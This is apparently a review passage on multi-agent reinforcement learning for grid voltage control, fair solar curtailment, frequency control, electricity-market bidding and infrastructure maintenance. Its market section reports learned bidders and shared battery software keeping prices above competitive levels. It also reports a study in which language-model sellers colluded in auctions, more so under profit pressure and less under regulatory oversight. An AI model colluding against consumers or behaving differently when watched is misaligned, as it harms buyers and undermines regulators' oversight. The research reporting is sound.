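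| Voltage | Distance | Squared distance | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0250 |

When the voltage rises from 1.04 to 1.06, the distance penalty grows by half, while the bowl penalty becomes almost eight times as large. The bowl thus gives agents little reason to use reactive power to adjust a voltage that is already acceptable. On the 141-bus grid, one method kept all voltages within limits 91.6% of the time with the bowl and 92.3% with the distance penalty, but its losses were 11% lower with the bowl. On the largest grid, all voltages were within limits 67.7% of the time with the bowl and 77.7% with the distance penalty.

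The agents are rewarded only for meeting the operator's goal. Wang and colleagues assume that homeowners or companies own the panels, but the reward does not include the owners' power sales. The agents also can't curtail real power, and each inverter has 20% spare capacity, so the benchmark is a cooperative problem that leaves out the conflict over who has to sell less.

### How the agents compare with a simple rule

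The main conventional method is *droop control*, a rule that needs only the voltage at the inverter. The further the voltage is above 1.00, the more reactive power the inverter absorbs, up to its capacity. When the voltage is below 1.00, the inverter feeds reactive power into the grid. The other baseline, optimal power flow, uses an exact model of the grid to calculate the settings with the lowest losses.

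The table shows the share of time in which every voltage was within limits. The learned methods in it all used the distance penalty.

| | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70.6% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
| Droop control | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Optimal power flow | 100% | 100% | 86.8% |
| COMA | 97.0% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| SQDDPG | 87.2% | 96.0% | 29.6% |
| MADDPG | 92.0% | 92.3% | 77.7% |
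| Independent DDPG | 90.3% | 71.9% | 36.7% |

DDPG is a learning method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as an amount of reactive power. MADDPG adds centralised training, and its lead over independent DDPG grows from less than 2 percentage points on the smallest grid to 41 on the largest. This suggests that centralised training matters more as agents are added, although the grids also differ in ways other than size. COMA and SQDDPG also estimate each agent's contribution to the shared reward. Each was the best learned method on one grid, but neither did well on the largest.

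No learned method controlled voltage as well as droop control on any grid. MADDPG had 13% lower losses than droop control on the smallest grid, but 15% higher losses on the largest. Droop control has an advantage in this comparison because inverters adjust to the local voltage almost continuously, while the agents act every three minutes. It would have the same advantage in practice, so an operator would have little reason to give it up.

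The results for high voltages are worse than they appear in the table. On the largest grid, without control, an average of 15.6% of buses had low voltage caused by heavy consumption, and 2.5% had high voltage caused by solar panels. MADDPG reduced the first share to 0.1% but the second only to 2.2%. On a winter day when the voltage needed no correction, the agents pushed it towards the lower limit.

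Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Newer comparisons with droop control have mostly been close. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses the batteries of parked electric cars to control voltage. Without control, the average voltage was too low for 13 hours. With the cars' constraints included, it was too low for 12 hours with a learned controller and 11 with droop control. Without those constraints, it was too low for 6 hours with either. Under heavy load, it was too low for 17 hours regardless of method.

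*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark that also includes batteries and flexible consumption, reports losses of 0.2052 MW without control, 0.2031 MW with droop control and 0.1974 MW with independent PPO agents, almost 3% less than with droop control. But the voltage in these tests never rose above 1.00, even with twice the solar capacity, so the tests don't show whether learning helps with the voltage rise that solar panels cause.

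### Penalties, corrections and proofs

A voltage penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. One alternative is an adjustable penalty, which worked badly in the transmission grid but did better in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), where agents control car charging stations. Combined with a neural network that uses past observations, it reduced voltage violations by about 45% compared with other learning methods. Almost all the voltages at the far end stayed above the lower limit, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

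Another approach, used in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), is a safety guard that changes any action that would lead to an unsafe voltage. Agents with the guard earned more reward in training than agents that only received penalties. The reliability of such a guard depends on how accurately it predicts the voltage.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove a different property, namely that the inverters will not make the voltage oscillate. Suppose the voltage without correction is 1.06, X is 0.05, and the inverter follows a steep rule, absorbing 30 units of reactive power for each unit of voltage above 1.00. The inverter absorbs 1.8 units and the voltage drops to 0.97. Under the same rule it then feeds in 0.9 units, which raises the voltage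 to 1.105, and the swings keep growing. If the inverter instead moves only halfway to the new setting each time, the voltage goes from 1.06 to 1.015, 1.026 and 1.023, and settles at 1.024.

Yuan and colleagues design neural networks that control inverters so that their reactive power responses, taken together, always oppose changes in voltage. They prove that the voltages then settle if the controllers adjust in small enough steps. The proof uses a simplified model of the grid, and for the full equations it holds only near the point where the voltages settle. It also doesn't guarantee that this point is within the voltage limits, because the inverters may not have enough capacity to bring the voltages that far. The controllers learned by copying optimal solutions, not by trial and error.

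All these learned controllers ran in simulation. *OptiQU* (2026), a project on coordinated voltage control, describes a way to test controllers before using them in the field. The method connects real inverters, car chargers and batteries in a laboratory to a real-time simulation of the rest of the grid, and imitates the communication links. Researchers could use the same method to test a learned policy, including how it responds to delayed messages.

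### Private data and lost messages

In the 2021 benchmark, the grid operator collects measurements and sends them to every agent in the region. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the data are not directly related to the owners' profits. But household data can be sensitive in other ways, for example by showing when people are at home.

*Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) trains each agent on measurements from its own location, so no central trainer has to collect them. This makes it harder for the agents to work together, because the voltage at a house also depends on its neighbours. If the neighbours do nothing to regulate it, an agent may have to take much stronger action. Voltage violations are also rare, so each agent has few examples to learn from.

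Yuan and colleagues' method works whether all, some or none of the inverters communicate. They tested all three cases on a model of the University of California, San Diego campus grid with 13 solar sites, and found that communication improved control. The proof shows that noisy measurements and communication errors can move the voltage only a limited distance from its settling point.

Agents can also exchange information during training without a shared reward. In *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2020) had agents with local rewards agree on a group policy. The method performed as well as a single agent on standard test grids and was designed to keep working if communication or a controller fails.

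### What counts as fair curtailment

In *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, de Nijs and colleagues (2022) compare three definitions of fairness. Suppose one house could export 4 kW and another 8 kW, both affect the voltage equally, and the operator has to curtail 3 kW in total.

| Aim | Small system exports | Large system exports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal curtailment | 2.5 kW | 6.5 kW |
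| Equal percentage curtailed | 3 kW | 6 kW |
| Exports as equal as possible | 4 kW | 5 kW |

The owner of the large system would prefer equal curtailment, while the owner of the small one would prefer equal exports. In a simulation with ten homes, Wei and colleagues trained one central agent for each definition of fairness, applied either at every moment or over a whole day. When the definitions were applied over a whole day, the agent aiming for equal exports curtailed more than twice as much as the one aiming for equal curtailment.

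Vassallo, Benzerga and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks*, measured how much performance is lost by treating solar owners fairly on a simulated street with 20 of them. One central agent set the reactive power of every inverter, and solar output was curtailed when an inverter ran out of capacity. The researchers trained three versions of the agent, each with a different reward, and tested them on about eight months of data. All three solved the voltage problems.

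| The reward penalises | Solar output curtailed |
|---|---|
| Voltage deviations | 44% |
| Voltage deviations and large actions | 5.6% |
| Voltage deviations, large actions and unequal curtailment | 18% |

They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone loses the same amount and close to 1 if one owner bears the whole loss. The version that curtailed 44% looked fair by this measure because it took a lot from everyone. A policy can therefore have a low Gini index and still be unattractive to owners.

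Adding the fairness penalty to the second version more than tripled curtailment. Owners together sold 82% of their possible output instead of 94.4%, a relative drop of about 13%. The penalty made equal treatment more common, but the Gini index still ranged from 0.16 to 0.95 at different moments, and at 0.95 a single owner bore all the curtailment.

These rewards reflect the owners' interests more than the 2021 benchmark does. Wei and colleagues' agent gets a higher reward when households keep more of their output, and the rewards in both studies include a penalty for unequal treatment. But the designers still choose how to define unequal treatment and how much weight to give it, and one central agent decides for everybody. No agent bargains for its own owner, unlike in electricity markets, where agents compete for profit.

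An operator could also let the most useful sites export and share the money. In *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations*, Rhodes and Mathieu (2026) used optimisation instead of learning to calculate export limits for 55 sites with a total capacity of 37.66 units. The highest possible total export was 22.43 units, but most of the remote sites could then export nothing. Equal limits reduced the total by 47%, to 11.82 units, though the researchers had deliberately congested the grid and placed the largest sites near the substation.

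In one payment scheme, each site first receives what it would have earned under equal limits, about 0.21 units' worth. The sites then divide the remaining 10.61 units' worth in proportion to what they are allowed to export. A site allowed to export nothing still earns 0.21, while one allowed to export 2 units earns about 1.16. This requires a company to sell all the sites' power together and pay the owners. Money is also poor compensation for limits on consumption, since a household might be unable to run its air conditioning.

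Curtailment also affects people who don't yet have panels. *Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment* (2025) found that curtailing about 5% of solar output could make room for about 50% more solar capacity. Existing owners would lose some sales so that others could connect.

*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) shows that existing curtailment schemes apply the same bargaining rule from different reference points. The choice between these schemes depends on what each owner has a right to expect from the grid, and training an agent cannot determine that.

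### Balancing frequency and cost

Generators have to keep the grid's frequency steady as well as its voltage. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds production and rises when production exceeds consumption. Each generator can react to the frequency it measures, but finding the cheapest way to divide production among them has traditionally required a central operator.

Mello, Apostolopoulou and Alonso (2020), in *Cost Efficient Distributed Load Frequency Control in Power Systems*, trained agents for three simulated generators to control frequency and keep costs low. In one version, a single reward combined the two goals. To lower costs, it rewarded agents for dividing the current total production in the cheapest way, because rewarding low cost alone would have let them save money by producing too little. The frequency stayed within 0.12 Hz of its normal value, well inside the permitted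 0.5 Hz.

In the other version, they trained separate agents for frequency and cost, then took a weighted average of their actions. With 70% of the weight on frequency, the two sets of agents worked against each other. The frequency agents had learned to balance the grid mainly with one generator, which was the least cost-efficient. If the frequency agents called for 3 more units from that generator and the cost agents called for 7 fewer, the weighted actions would cancel out, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. In the simulation, this kind of cancellation left the frequency about 0.03 Hz too low.

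With 70% of the weight on cost, this shift disappeared, the frequency stayed within 0.03 Hz of normal, and the division of production among the generators was close to the cheapest. So giving a goal more weight doesn't always improve its result. Separate agents let operators change the weights without retraining, and if the cost data become unavailable, the frequency agents can continue alone. But all except the frequency-only agents need the generators' combined control signal, which a central service still has to collect and distribute.

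## Power plants and batteries that learn to bid

In most of the grid and voltage studies, the agents worked towards a shared goal. In an electricity market, each bidding agent is instead rewarded for the profit of the company that owns its power plant or battery. If the agents learn to cooperate without a shared reward, consumers pay higher prices.

### An auction with one price

In a *uniform-price auction*, each seller offers amounts of power at prices it chooses. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover demand, and the most expensive accepted offer sets the price that every successful seller receives.

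Suppose two plants can each produce 60 MW at a cost of 20 per MWh. Demand is 100 MW, and a backup plant offers power at just above 80. To keep the example simple, A and B can each bid only 20 or 80. These are their profits per hour:

| | B bids 20 | B bids 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bids 20** | A 0, B 0 | A 3,600, B 2,400 |
| **A bids 80** | A 2,400, B 3,600 | A 3,000, B 3,000 |

If both bid 20, the price only covers their costs. If A alone bids 80, B sells all its 60 MW, but the operator still needs 40 MW from A, so the price is 80. At a profit of 60 per MW, A then earns 40 × 60 = 2,400 and B earns 60 × 60 = 3,600. If both bid 80 and split the demand equally, each earns 50 × 60 = 3,000.

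A can profit from a high bid without B's cooperation, even in a single auction. If B bids 20, A earns 2,400 by bidding 80 and nothing by bidding 20. A has this *market power* because B cannot meet all the demand alone.

When both bid 80, either plant could earn 600 more by switching to 20. They will keep their bids high only if they meet repeatedly and each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose A switches to 20, and B responds by bidding 20 from then on. A's best reply is to return to 80 and earn 2,400, so it gains 600 once and loses 600 in every later auction. The later losses count for 5,400 with a discount factor of 0.9, so A should not switch, but for only about 257 with a discount factor of 0.3, so A should switch. Coordinating in this way without an agreement is called *tacit collusion*.

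The price is 80 in both situations, so an observer cannot tell from it which one has occurred. The price would be more informative if demand were only 50 MW and the plants could bid any amount. Either plant could then take the whole market by slightly underbidding the other, and in a single auction this competition would push the price down to 20.

Even then, a lasting price of 80 would not prove collusion, because the agents may have stopped learning too early. Suppose A bid 79 early in training, when B was bidding 20, and sold nothing. Now that B bids 80, a bid of 79 would win A all 50 MW and earn 50 × 59 = 2,950, but A will not discover this if it never tries 79 again. Two such agents can both keep bidding 80 without any threat of retaliation. In a simulated financial market, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* found both causes of high profits: strategies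 triggered by price changes under some conditions, and a "self-confirming bias in learning" under others.

### Testing simulated generators for collusion

Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan (2022), in *The emerging threat of artificial intelligence on competition in liberalized electricity markets*, studied bidders that use deep Q-learning. They call an outcome collusive if every seller earns more than in any *Nash equilibrium*, a set of bids in which no seller can earn more by changing only its own bid. The table above has two such equilibria, each with one plant bidding 20 and the other 80. By this definition, two bids of 80 would not count as collusion, because A earns 3,000 from them but 3,600 in one of the equilibria.

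In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) consider the earlier study important evidence that learning agents can bid above competitive levels. But they point out that finding every equilibrium is impractical in a realistic market and that high profits alone do not prove collusion. They therefore tested how agents behave when one of them departs from the group's bidding pattern.

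The agents trained in 18 versions of a small market adapted from the 2022 study, with four generators that can produce 157 MW in total. The versions covered every combination of three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in the generators' costs, and power lines with or without limits. Each agent sees its own sales and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. It chooses how steeply its offers rise above its true cost. Training lasted 100,000 auctions, with a discount factor of 0.99.

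Without line limits, prices were modestly above the competitive level. Demand never exceeded 96 MW, and any three generators could cover that, so none was indispensable. With line limits, prices rose much further above the competitive level, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. A bottleneck can make one generator indispensable to nearby customers even if others have spare capacity.

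Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then examined three suspicious cases more closely, all with line limits. They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and watched how the others reacted. In the two cases with low demand, its rivals lowered their bids, which reduced its profit, and later returned to their old bids. In the third, with medium demand, its rivals did not retaliate, and the generator kept its gain.

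In another test, the generators took turns switching to whatever bid was best for them at that moment. In the two low-demand cases, the first changes were profitable, but profits generally ended up lower than with the bids the agents had learned. This would be expected if the agents had been avoiding a price war. The medium-demand case did not show this pattern, so the researchers attribute its high prices to market power.

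A further test makes the two low-demand cases less clear. The researchers retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and almost no memory. Retaliation necessarily disappeared, because an agent cannot punish a move it does not remember, but the bids did not consistently fall. If the threat of retaliation had been the main reason for the high prices, removing it should have lowered them. Much of the increase therefore probably came from market power, even in the cases that the researchers call consistent with collusion.

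The agents were also trained centrally, which competing companies would be unlikely to agree to, so the experiment does not show that separately trained agents would learn to retaliate. Every version of the experiment had four generators and used multi-agent TD3, a refinement of DDPG, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold with more bidders or a different learning method.

ASSUME, a simulator of short-term electricity markets, uses the same learning method, according to *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025). Anyone interpreting prices from such a simulator must know whether the agents have finished learning. In *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?*, Harder, Mitridati and colleagues propose checking this by calculating an upper bound by optimisation and comparing the learned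 results with it. An agent that earns far less than it could has missed profitable bids, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a skilled company would do.

### Batteries with the same bidding software

Battery operators buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few independent learning programs that traded a storable good this way, given only past prices and their own profits. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, describes the results as "seemingly collusive".

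Eschenbaum studied real bids submitted between April 2025 and February 2026 for 52 large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which holds an auction every five minutes. Eschenbaum used public sources to identify the software provider for 42 of the batteries. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, handled bidding for about two thirds of these batteries' capacity, often on behalf of owners who compete with each other.

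Eschenbaum looked for profitable sales that an owner had passed up. The method takes some of the capacity that a battery offered just above the market price in the evening peak, lowers the offer to that price, and recalculates the auction. It also accounts for the value of keeping the energy for later.

Suppose such a sale would earn the owner $100 but lower the price, costing other owners with the same software $150. An owner interested only in its own profit should make the sale, but software that gives the other owners' profits equal weight should reject it, because total profit would fall by $50. Any weight above two thirds on the other owners' profits is enough to prevent the sale.

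The weight that best fit the real bids was mostly close to 1 when a provider's software controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the market price. Below 30%, the bids showed no sign of this behaviour, and above 70%, too few cases involved several owners to test for it. Eschenbaum estimates that the behaviour cost consumers about A$5.5 million a year, and expects the cost to grow as companies build more batteries.

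An owner's market power cannot explain this result, because the calculation already includes the effect of a lower price on the owner's other batteries in the region. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, matched by number and capacity. The profits of batteries with the same software explained the bids better than the profits of any of these groups.

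Hidden costs, such as battery wear, are harder to rule out. For Fluence's software at provider shares of 30% to 40%, a hidden cost of $8 per MWh, less than the study's own benchmark of about $11, would be enough to explain the effect. Eschenbaum nonetheless concludes that hidden costs would have to be implausibly high at every share where the effect appears.

These findings do not show that the software learned to collude by trial and error. Eschenbaum infers the behaviour from bids and does not identify what in the software would cause it. In a January 2026 submission to the Australian government, Fluence (2026) writes that Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimises bids within fixed rules and limits set by the customer. Fluence contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which it considers impractical for batteries because the method can't reliably enforce physical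 limits.

The two sides also disagree about how much control people have. Fluence stresses that traders can override the software and that someone is on shift around the clock. Eschenbaum thinks the bids are so complex that owners rarely change them. Staff at the AEMC, the commission that makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, write in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* that they have heard some companies with automated bidding have no traders on duty overnight.

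Publishing more data seems to have had both good and bad effects. In July 2025, the market operator began to publish how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. In the sampled cases involving only energy bids, Eschenbaum found a missed gain of more than $1 in 21.7% of cases before the change and 8.8% after it, so batteries were using their energy better. But batteries with the same software in the same region also began to change their bids at more similar times, with the average correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.35. For batteries with different software, it stayed at about 0.04. Similar timing is not in itself evidence of collusion, since software using the same forecasts will often react at the same moment.

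### Language models as traders

Researchers have also tested language models as traders, though not in an electricity market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Pressure to make more profit made them collude sooner and more strongly, while regulatory oversight made them collude less. Using different models did not always reduce collusion.

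The effect of messages has limited relevance to tacit collusion. If power companies' agents agreed on prices in writing, the companies would be running an illegal cartel, and the messages could serve as evidence. The effect of profit pressure is more worrying, because any company might instruct its agent to earn more.

### Contracts, price caps and new competitors

Real markets have features that make high bids less attractive, and contracts are probably the most important. Suppose each plant in the first example has already sold 50 MW at a fixed price of 50 per MWh. If the auction price is lower, the buyer pays the plant the difference, and if it is higher, the plant pays the buyer.

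If both plants bid 20, each earns 50 × 30 = 1,500 from its contract and nothing in the auction. If A bids 80 instead, it earns 2,400 in the auction but owes 1,500 under the contract, which leaves 900, so A no longer benefits from its market power. Even if both bid 80, each earns 3,000 − 1,500 = 1,500, the same as if both bid 20.

AEMC staff expect contracts to reduce the risk of collusion, but less so over time. Contracts expire, and if auction prices stay high, sellers can demand higher prices in new ones.

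A price cap limits the gain from a high bid but may not remove it. With a cap of 40, A would still earn 40 × 20 = 800 by bidding 40 against B's 20. A cap can even help sellers coordinate by giving them an obvious price to aim for. The AEMC paper cites research on US credit card companies, whose prices tended to move towards a ceiling above the competitive level.

New competitors can remove market power. If a third 60 MW plant with the same cost also bid 20, it and B could meet all demand, and A would sell nothing at 80. In its January 2026 submission, Tesla (2026) argues that new owners are making the battery market more competitive, and notes that traditional energy companies won only two of 16 projects in a recent government tender. Eschenbaum's results weaken this argument, because new owners may add little competition if they use the same software as their rivals.

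### What regulators require

Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission consider the country's electricity market vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of its electricity in 2023, and sellers now compete in 288 auctions a day. Monitoring bids is difficult because companies submitted well over a million in October 2021 alone. It is also unclear whether Australian competition law covers collusion without an agreement. The staff recommend publishing only as much market data as efficient bidding requires. They also warn against revealing how much energy competitors can store, which is roughly what the July 2025 change did.

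The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* in August 2026. Automated systems now make the vast majority of bid changes for batteries and renewable plants. The AER holds companies responsible for these bids and sees more risk when companies cannot check or adjust them before submission. It expects companies that use an outside provider to ensure that their bids reflect only their own equipment, constraints and commercial aims. It also suggests that companies record the instructions and thresholds behind each automated change.

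The bulletin is not legally binding, but the market rules and competition law it refers to are. The AER had planned to include this guidance in a formal guideline but postponed the revision because a related market reform was delayed. One company's records could show why its software made a bid but might not show whether the software also took other owners' profits into account. Eschenbaum could test for this only by comparing many owners' bids and recalculating the auctions.

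Companies that use algorithmic trading in the European Union must notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. In *ACER highlights 'balanced approach' to regulate algo trading in energy markets* (2026), Bulusu reports that the agency wants to preserve the efficiency gains from such trading and make sure enforcement keeps up with its speed and scale. European authorities were reviewing 453 possible breaches of the EU's energy trading rules at the end of March 2026, according to Mondo Visione (2026), but this figure is not limited to cases involving algorithms.

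## Inspection and repair with one agent per component

Bridges, roads and wind farms consist of many parts that wear out at different speeds, and their owners regularly have to decide which parts to inspect and which to repair. Researchers have trained teams of agents to make these decisions, with one agent per component. Unlike the bidders in an electricity market, these agents work for a single owner and all receive the same reward, which is the negative of the total cost. Cooperation is still hard because each agent usually observes only the condition of its own component, while the value of repairing that component depends on the other components.

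### Estimating hidden damage

A crack can grow in a steel joint for years without anyone seeing it. The owner therefore works with a *damage estimate*, which gives a probability for each condition the component might be in. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use three conditions: undamaged, badly damaged and failed. For one of their components, the estimate develops like this:

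| | Undamaged | Badly damaged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| One period later, without inspection | 49.2% | 45.6% | 5.2% |
| If an inspection reports no damage | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| If an inspection reports bad damage | 21.1% | 78.3% | 0.6% |

In each period, an undamaged component has an 18% chance of becoming badly damaged, and a badly damaged one has a 13% chance of failing. The probability of failure after one period is therefore 40% × 13%, or 5.2%.

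Inspections can be wrong. In this case, they report bad damage for 20% of undamaged components, 80% of badly damaged ones and 5% of failed ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each condition by the chance that a component in that condition would get the report. For a report of bad damage, the products are 9.8%, 36.5% and 0.3%. Dividing each by their total of 46.6% gives the updated probabilities in the last row.

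In each period, the agent can wait, inspect or repair. Waiting costs nothing at first, but the component may deteriorate. Repairing this component costs 50 and succeeds 95% of the time. An inspection costs 5 but fixes nothing, so it is worth doing only if its result could change what the agent does next.

### How many components may fail

Engineers describe many structures as *k-out-of-n systems*, which work as long as at least k of their n components work. Such a system has no redundancy when k equals n and the most redundancy when k is 1. The table shows the risk that a four-component system fails when each component independently has a 10% chance of failing.

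| Components needed | The system fails if | Chance of system failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | any component fails | 34% |
| 3 of 4 | at least two fail | 5.2% |
| 2 of 4 | at least three fail | 0.37% |
| 1 of 4 | all four fail | 0.01% |

Suppose a system has four components, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and a repair reduces one component's chance to zero. If the system needs all four, its risk of failure is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the repair lowers it by about 7 percentage points. If one working component is enough, the risk is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, and the repair lowers it by only 0.01 points. But if the other three have already failed, the same repair lowers the risk by 10 points. An agent that sees only its own component can't tell whether the others have failed.

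### A benchmark with up to 100 agents

*IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023) provides three types of simulated environment in which fatigue cracks grow from year to year. The total cost is the sum of inspection costs, repair costs and the risk of failure, which is the probability of a system failure times its cost. The owner has no budget limit and no goal other than minimising this total.

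In the simplest type, the agents manage a k-out-of-n system for 30 years. Each agent sees the current year and the damage estimate for its own component.

In the correlated type, the components tend to have similar initial defects, for example because they come from the same factory. Inspecting one component therefore provides information about the others, and all agents receive the same summary of this information.

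The last type is an offshore wind farm that operates for 20 years. Each turbine has one agent for a component above the water and another for a component below it. A third component lies under the seabed, where nobody can inspect or repair it, and the turbine fails if any of the three fails. Underwater inspections are less reliable than those above water and cost four times as much. By the benchmark's formula, an inspection finds a 1-millimetre crack 79% of the time above water and 47% below.

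Leroy and colleagues tested each environment with and without a *campaign cost*, a fixed charge of 5 for every year in which any agent inspects or repairs a component. It represents shared expenses such as sending out a ship. Each inspection in the k-out-of-n systems then adds 0.2. Inspecting ten components in ten different years costs 10 × 5.2 = 52, while inspecting them all in one year costs 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7. The agents can save money if they learn to act in the same year.

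The researchers compared seven learning methods, five of which are CTDE methods. QMIX, QVMix and QPLEX split a team value among the agents, while COMA and FACMAC use a central critic. The other two methods are independent Q-learning and central Q-learning, in which one program chooses for all components. With three options per component, 100 components have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of actions, so the researchers tested central Q-learning only on systems with up to five agents.

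The baseline is a rule based on engineering practice. At regular intervals, it inspects the components most likely to fail and repairs any in which it finds a crack. For each environment, Leroy and colleagues tried every combination of interval and number of inspections and kept the best.

### Where centralised training helped

The CTDE methods beat the tuned rule in most environments. The table shows how much lower the cost was with QMIX, one of the most consistent methods, in the best of ten training runs.

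| Saving compared with the tuned rule | 2 or 3 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-out-of-n | 22% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| k-out-of-n, campaign cost | 3% | 9% | 27% | 28% |
| Correlated | 25% | 30% | 11% | −15% |
| Correlated, campaign cost | 14% | 18% | 37% | 24% |
| Wind farm | 60% | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Wind farm, campaign cost | 17% | 52% | 65% | 67% |

Without campaign costs, learning's advantage over the rule shrank as the number of agents grew. In the correlated system with 100 components, QMIX cost 15% more than the rule, but FACMAC cost 46% less. The choice of learning method can therefore matter more than the choice between learning and a rule.

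Campaign costs largely reversed the pattern. The rule groups inspections automatically, which makes it hard to beat in a small system. In a system with 50 or more components, at least one needs attention every year, so the owner pays the campaign cost anyway and grouping matters less.

Central Q-learning also did well when the agents had to coordinate their timing. In five of the six small environments with campaign costs, its best run cost less than the best run of any other method. For a single turbine, for example, it cost 48.9, compared with 51.8 for QMIX. Without campaign costs, central Q-learning never beat the best CTDE method.

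The large savings on wind farms may be partly due to a weak baseline. The baseline rule requires repairing every detected crack, even if it is small or the wind farm is about to close. Leroy and colleagues suggest that the wind farms' shorter lifetime and more expensive inspections may explain the larger gap.

Training 100 agents together can also produce a more expensive policy for a wind farm than copying one trained on a single turbine. Without campaign costs, the turbines do not affect one another. QMIX's best policy for one turbine cost 23.3, so using a copy of it on each of 50 turbines would cost 1,165. The best policy from training all 100 agents at once cost 1,224, about 5% more. Each turbine posed the same problem in both cases, but training all the agents together made each pair's contribution to the reward harder to recognise.

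### Teams that learned to do nothing

Independent Q-learning failed on the largest systems. Its best run on the wind farm with 100 agents cost 5,785, almost twice as much as the rule. COMA cost the same, and neither figure changed when campaign costs were included. These matches would be very unlikely if the agents had inspected or repaired anything, so they had almost certainly learned to always wait.

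Credit assignment is a plausible explanation. When an agent repairs its component, the team reward immediately falls by the cost of the repair, but the reduction in risk is hard to recognise while 99 other agents are also trying random actions.

Leroy and colleagues write that the CTDE methods clearly outperformed independent learning everywhere, but in small systems the best runs were often close. With ten agents on a wind farm, independent Q-learning cost 120.8 and QMIX cost 118.4. In the correlated system with five components, independent Q-learning cost slightly less than QMIX, at 20.2 against 20.4, although QPLEX beat both.

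The best of ten runs can also misrepresent a method. Leroy and colleagues report that results varied little between runs for QMIX and QVMix but a lot for FACMAC, and varied more in correlated systems. Even FACMAC's best run with four agents on a wind farm cost slightly more than the rule.

Bhustali and Andriotis (2025), in *Assessing the Optimality of Decentralized Inspection and Maintenance Policies*, found much larger differences in a system with five components. These are the costs when one working component is enough:

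| | Best run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 366 | 372 |
| Local agents, central critic | 286 | 13,311 |
| Local agents, independent learning | 297 | 5,443 |

Local agents could do far better or far worse than a tuned rule, which had a cost of 1,486. In one failed run of independent learning, four of the five agents kept waiting even after the whole system had failed, and only one made the necessary repairs.

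Bhustali and Andriotis conclude that central critics consistently improved on independent learning. Their table of averages does not support this, since independent learners had lower average costs in all five versions of the system, which ranged from needing only one component to needing all five.

The best local team was also cheaper than the best central controller. A central controller can in principle copy anything a local team does, so this controller had not found the best plan. Comparing learned policies therefore could not show how much the owner loses by dividing control among agents.

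### Measuring the loss from dividing control

To measure this loss, Bhustali and colleagues reduced the problem to four components and calculated a near-optimal central plan with a conventional planning program. They define the *price of decentralisation* as the extra cost compared with this plan:

(cost with separate agents − cost of the central plan) / cost of the central plan

If the system needs only one working component, the central plan costs 50.4. The best team of local agents cost 53.6, which is 6.3% more.

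The researchers trained nine methods ten times each on every version of the system, from the one that needs a single component to the one that needs all four. Two of these methods use a central learner that chooses a combination of actions for the whole system. The other seven choose each agent's action separately. The last column of the table averages the best runs of these seven methods.

| Components needed | Cost of central plan | Tuned rule | Central Q-learning | Separate agents |
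|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | +22% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | +18% | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | +15% | +2.2% | +5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | +39% | +0.8% | +10.3% |

When the system needs every component, dividing control among agents hardly reduces performance, because each agent should keep its own component in good condition whatever the others do. The loss grows with redundancy, but even when one working component is enough, the learned policies were much cheaper than the tuned rule.

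Dividing control accounts for only part of the loss. When three components were needed, central Q-learning did slightly worse than the separate agents, so the 2.2% loss could come from the difficulty of learning. When one was needed, central Q-learning came within 1% of the plan, so most of the 10.3% loss probably comes from dividing control.

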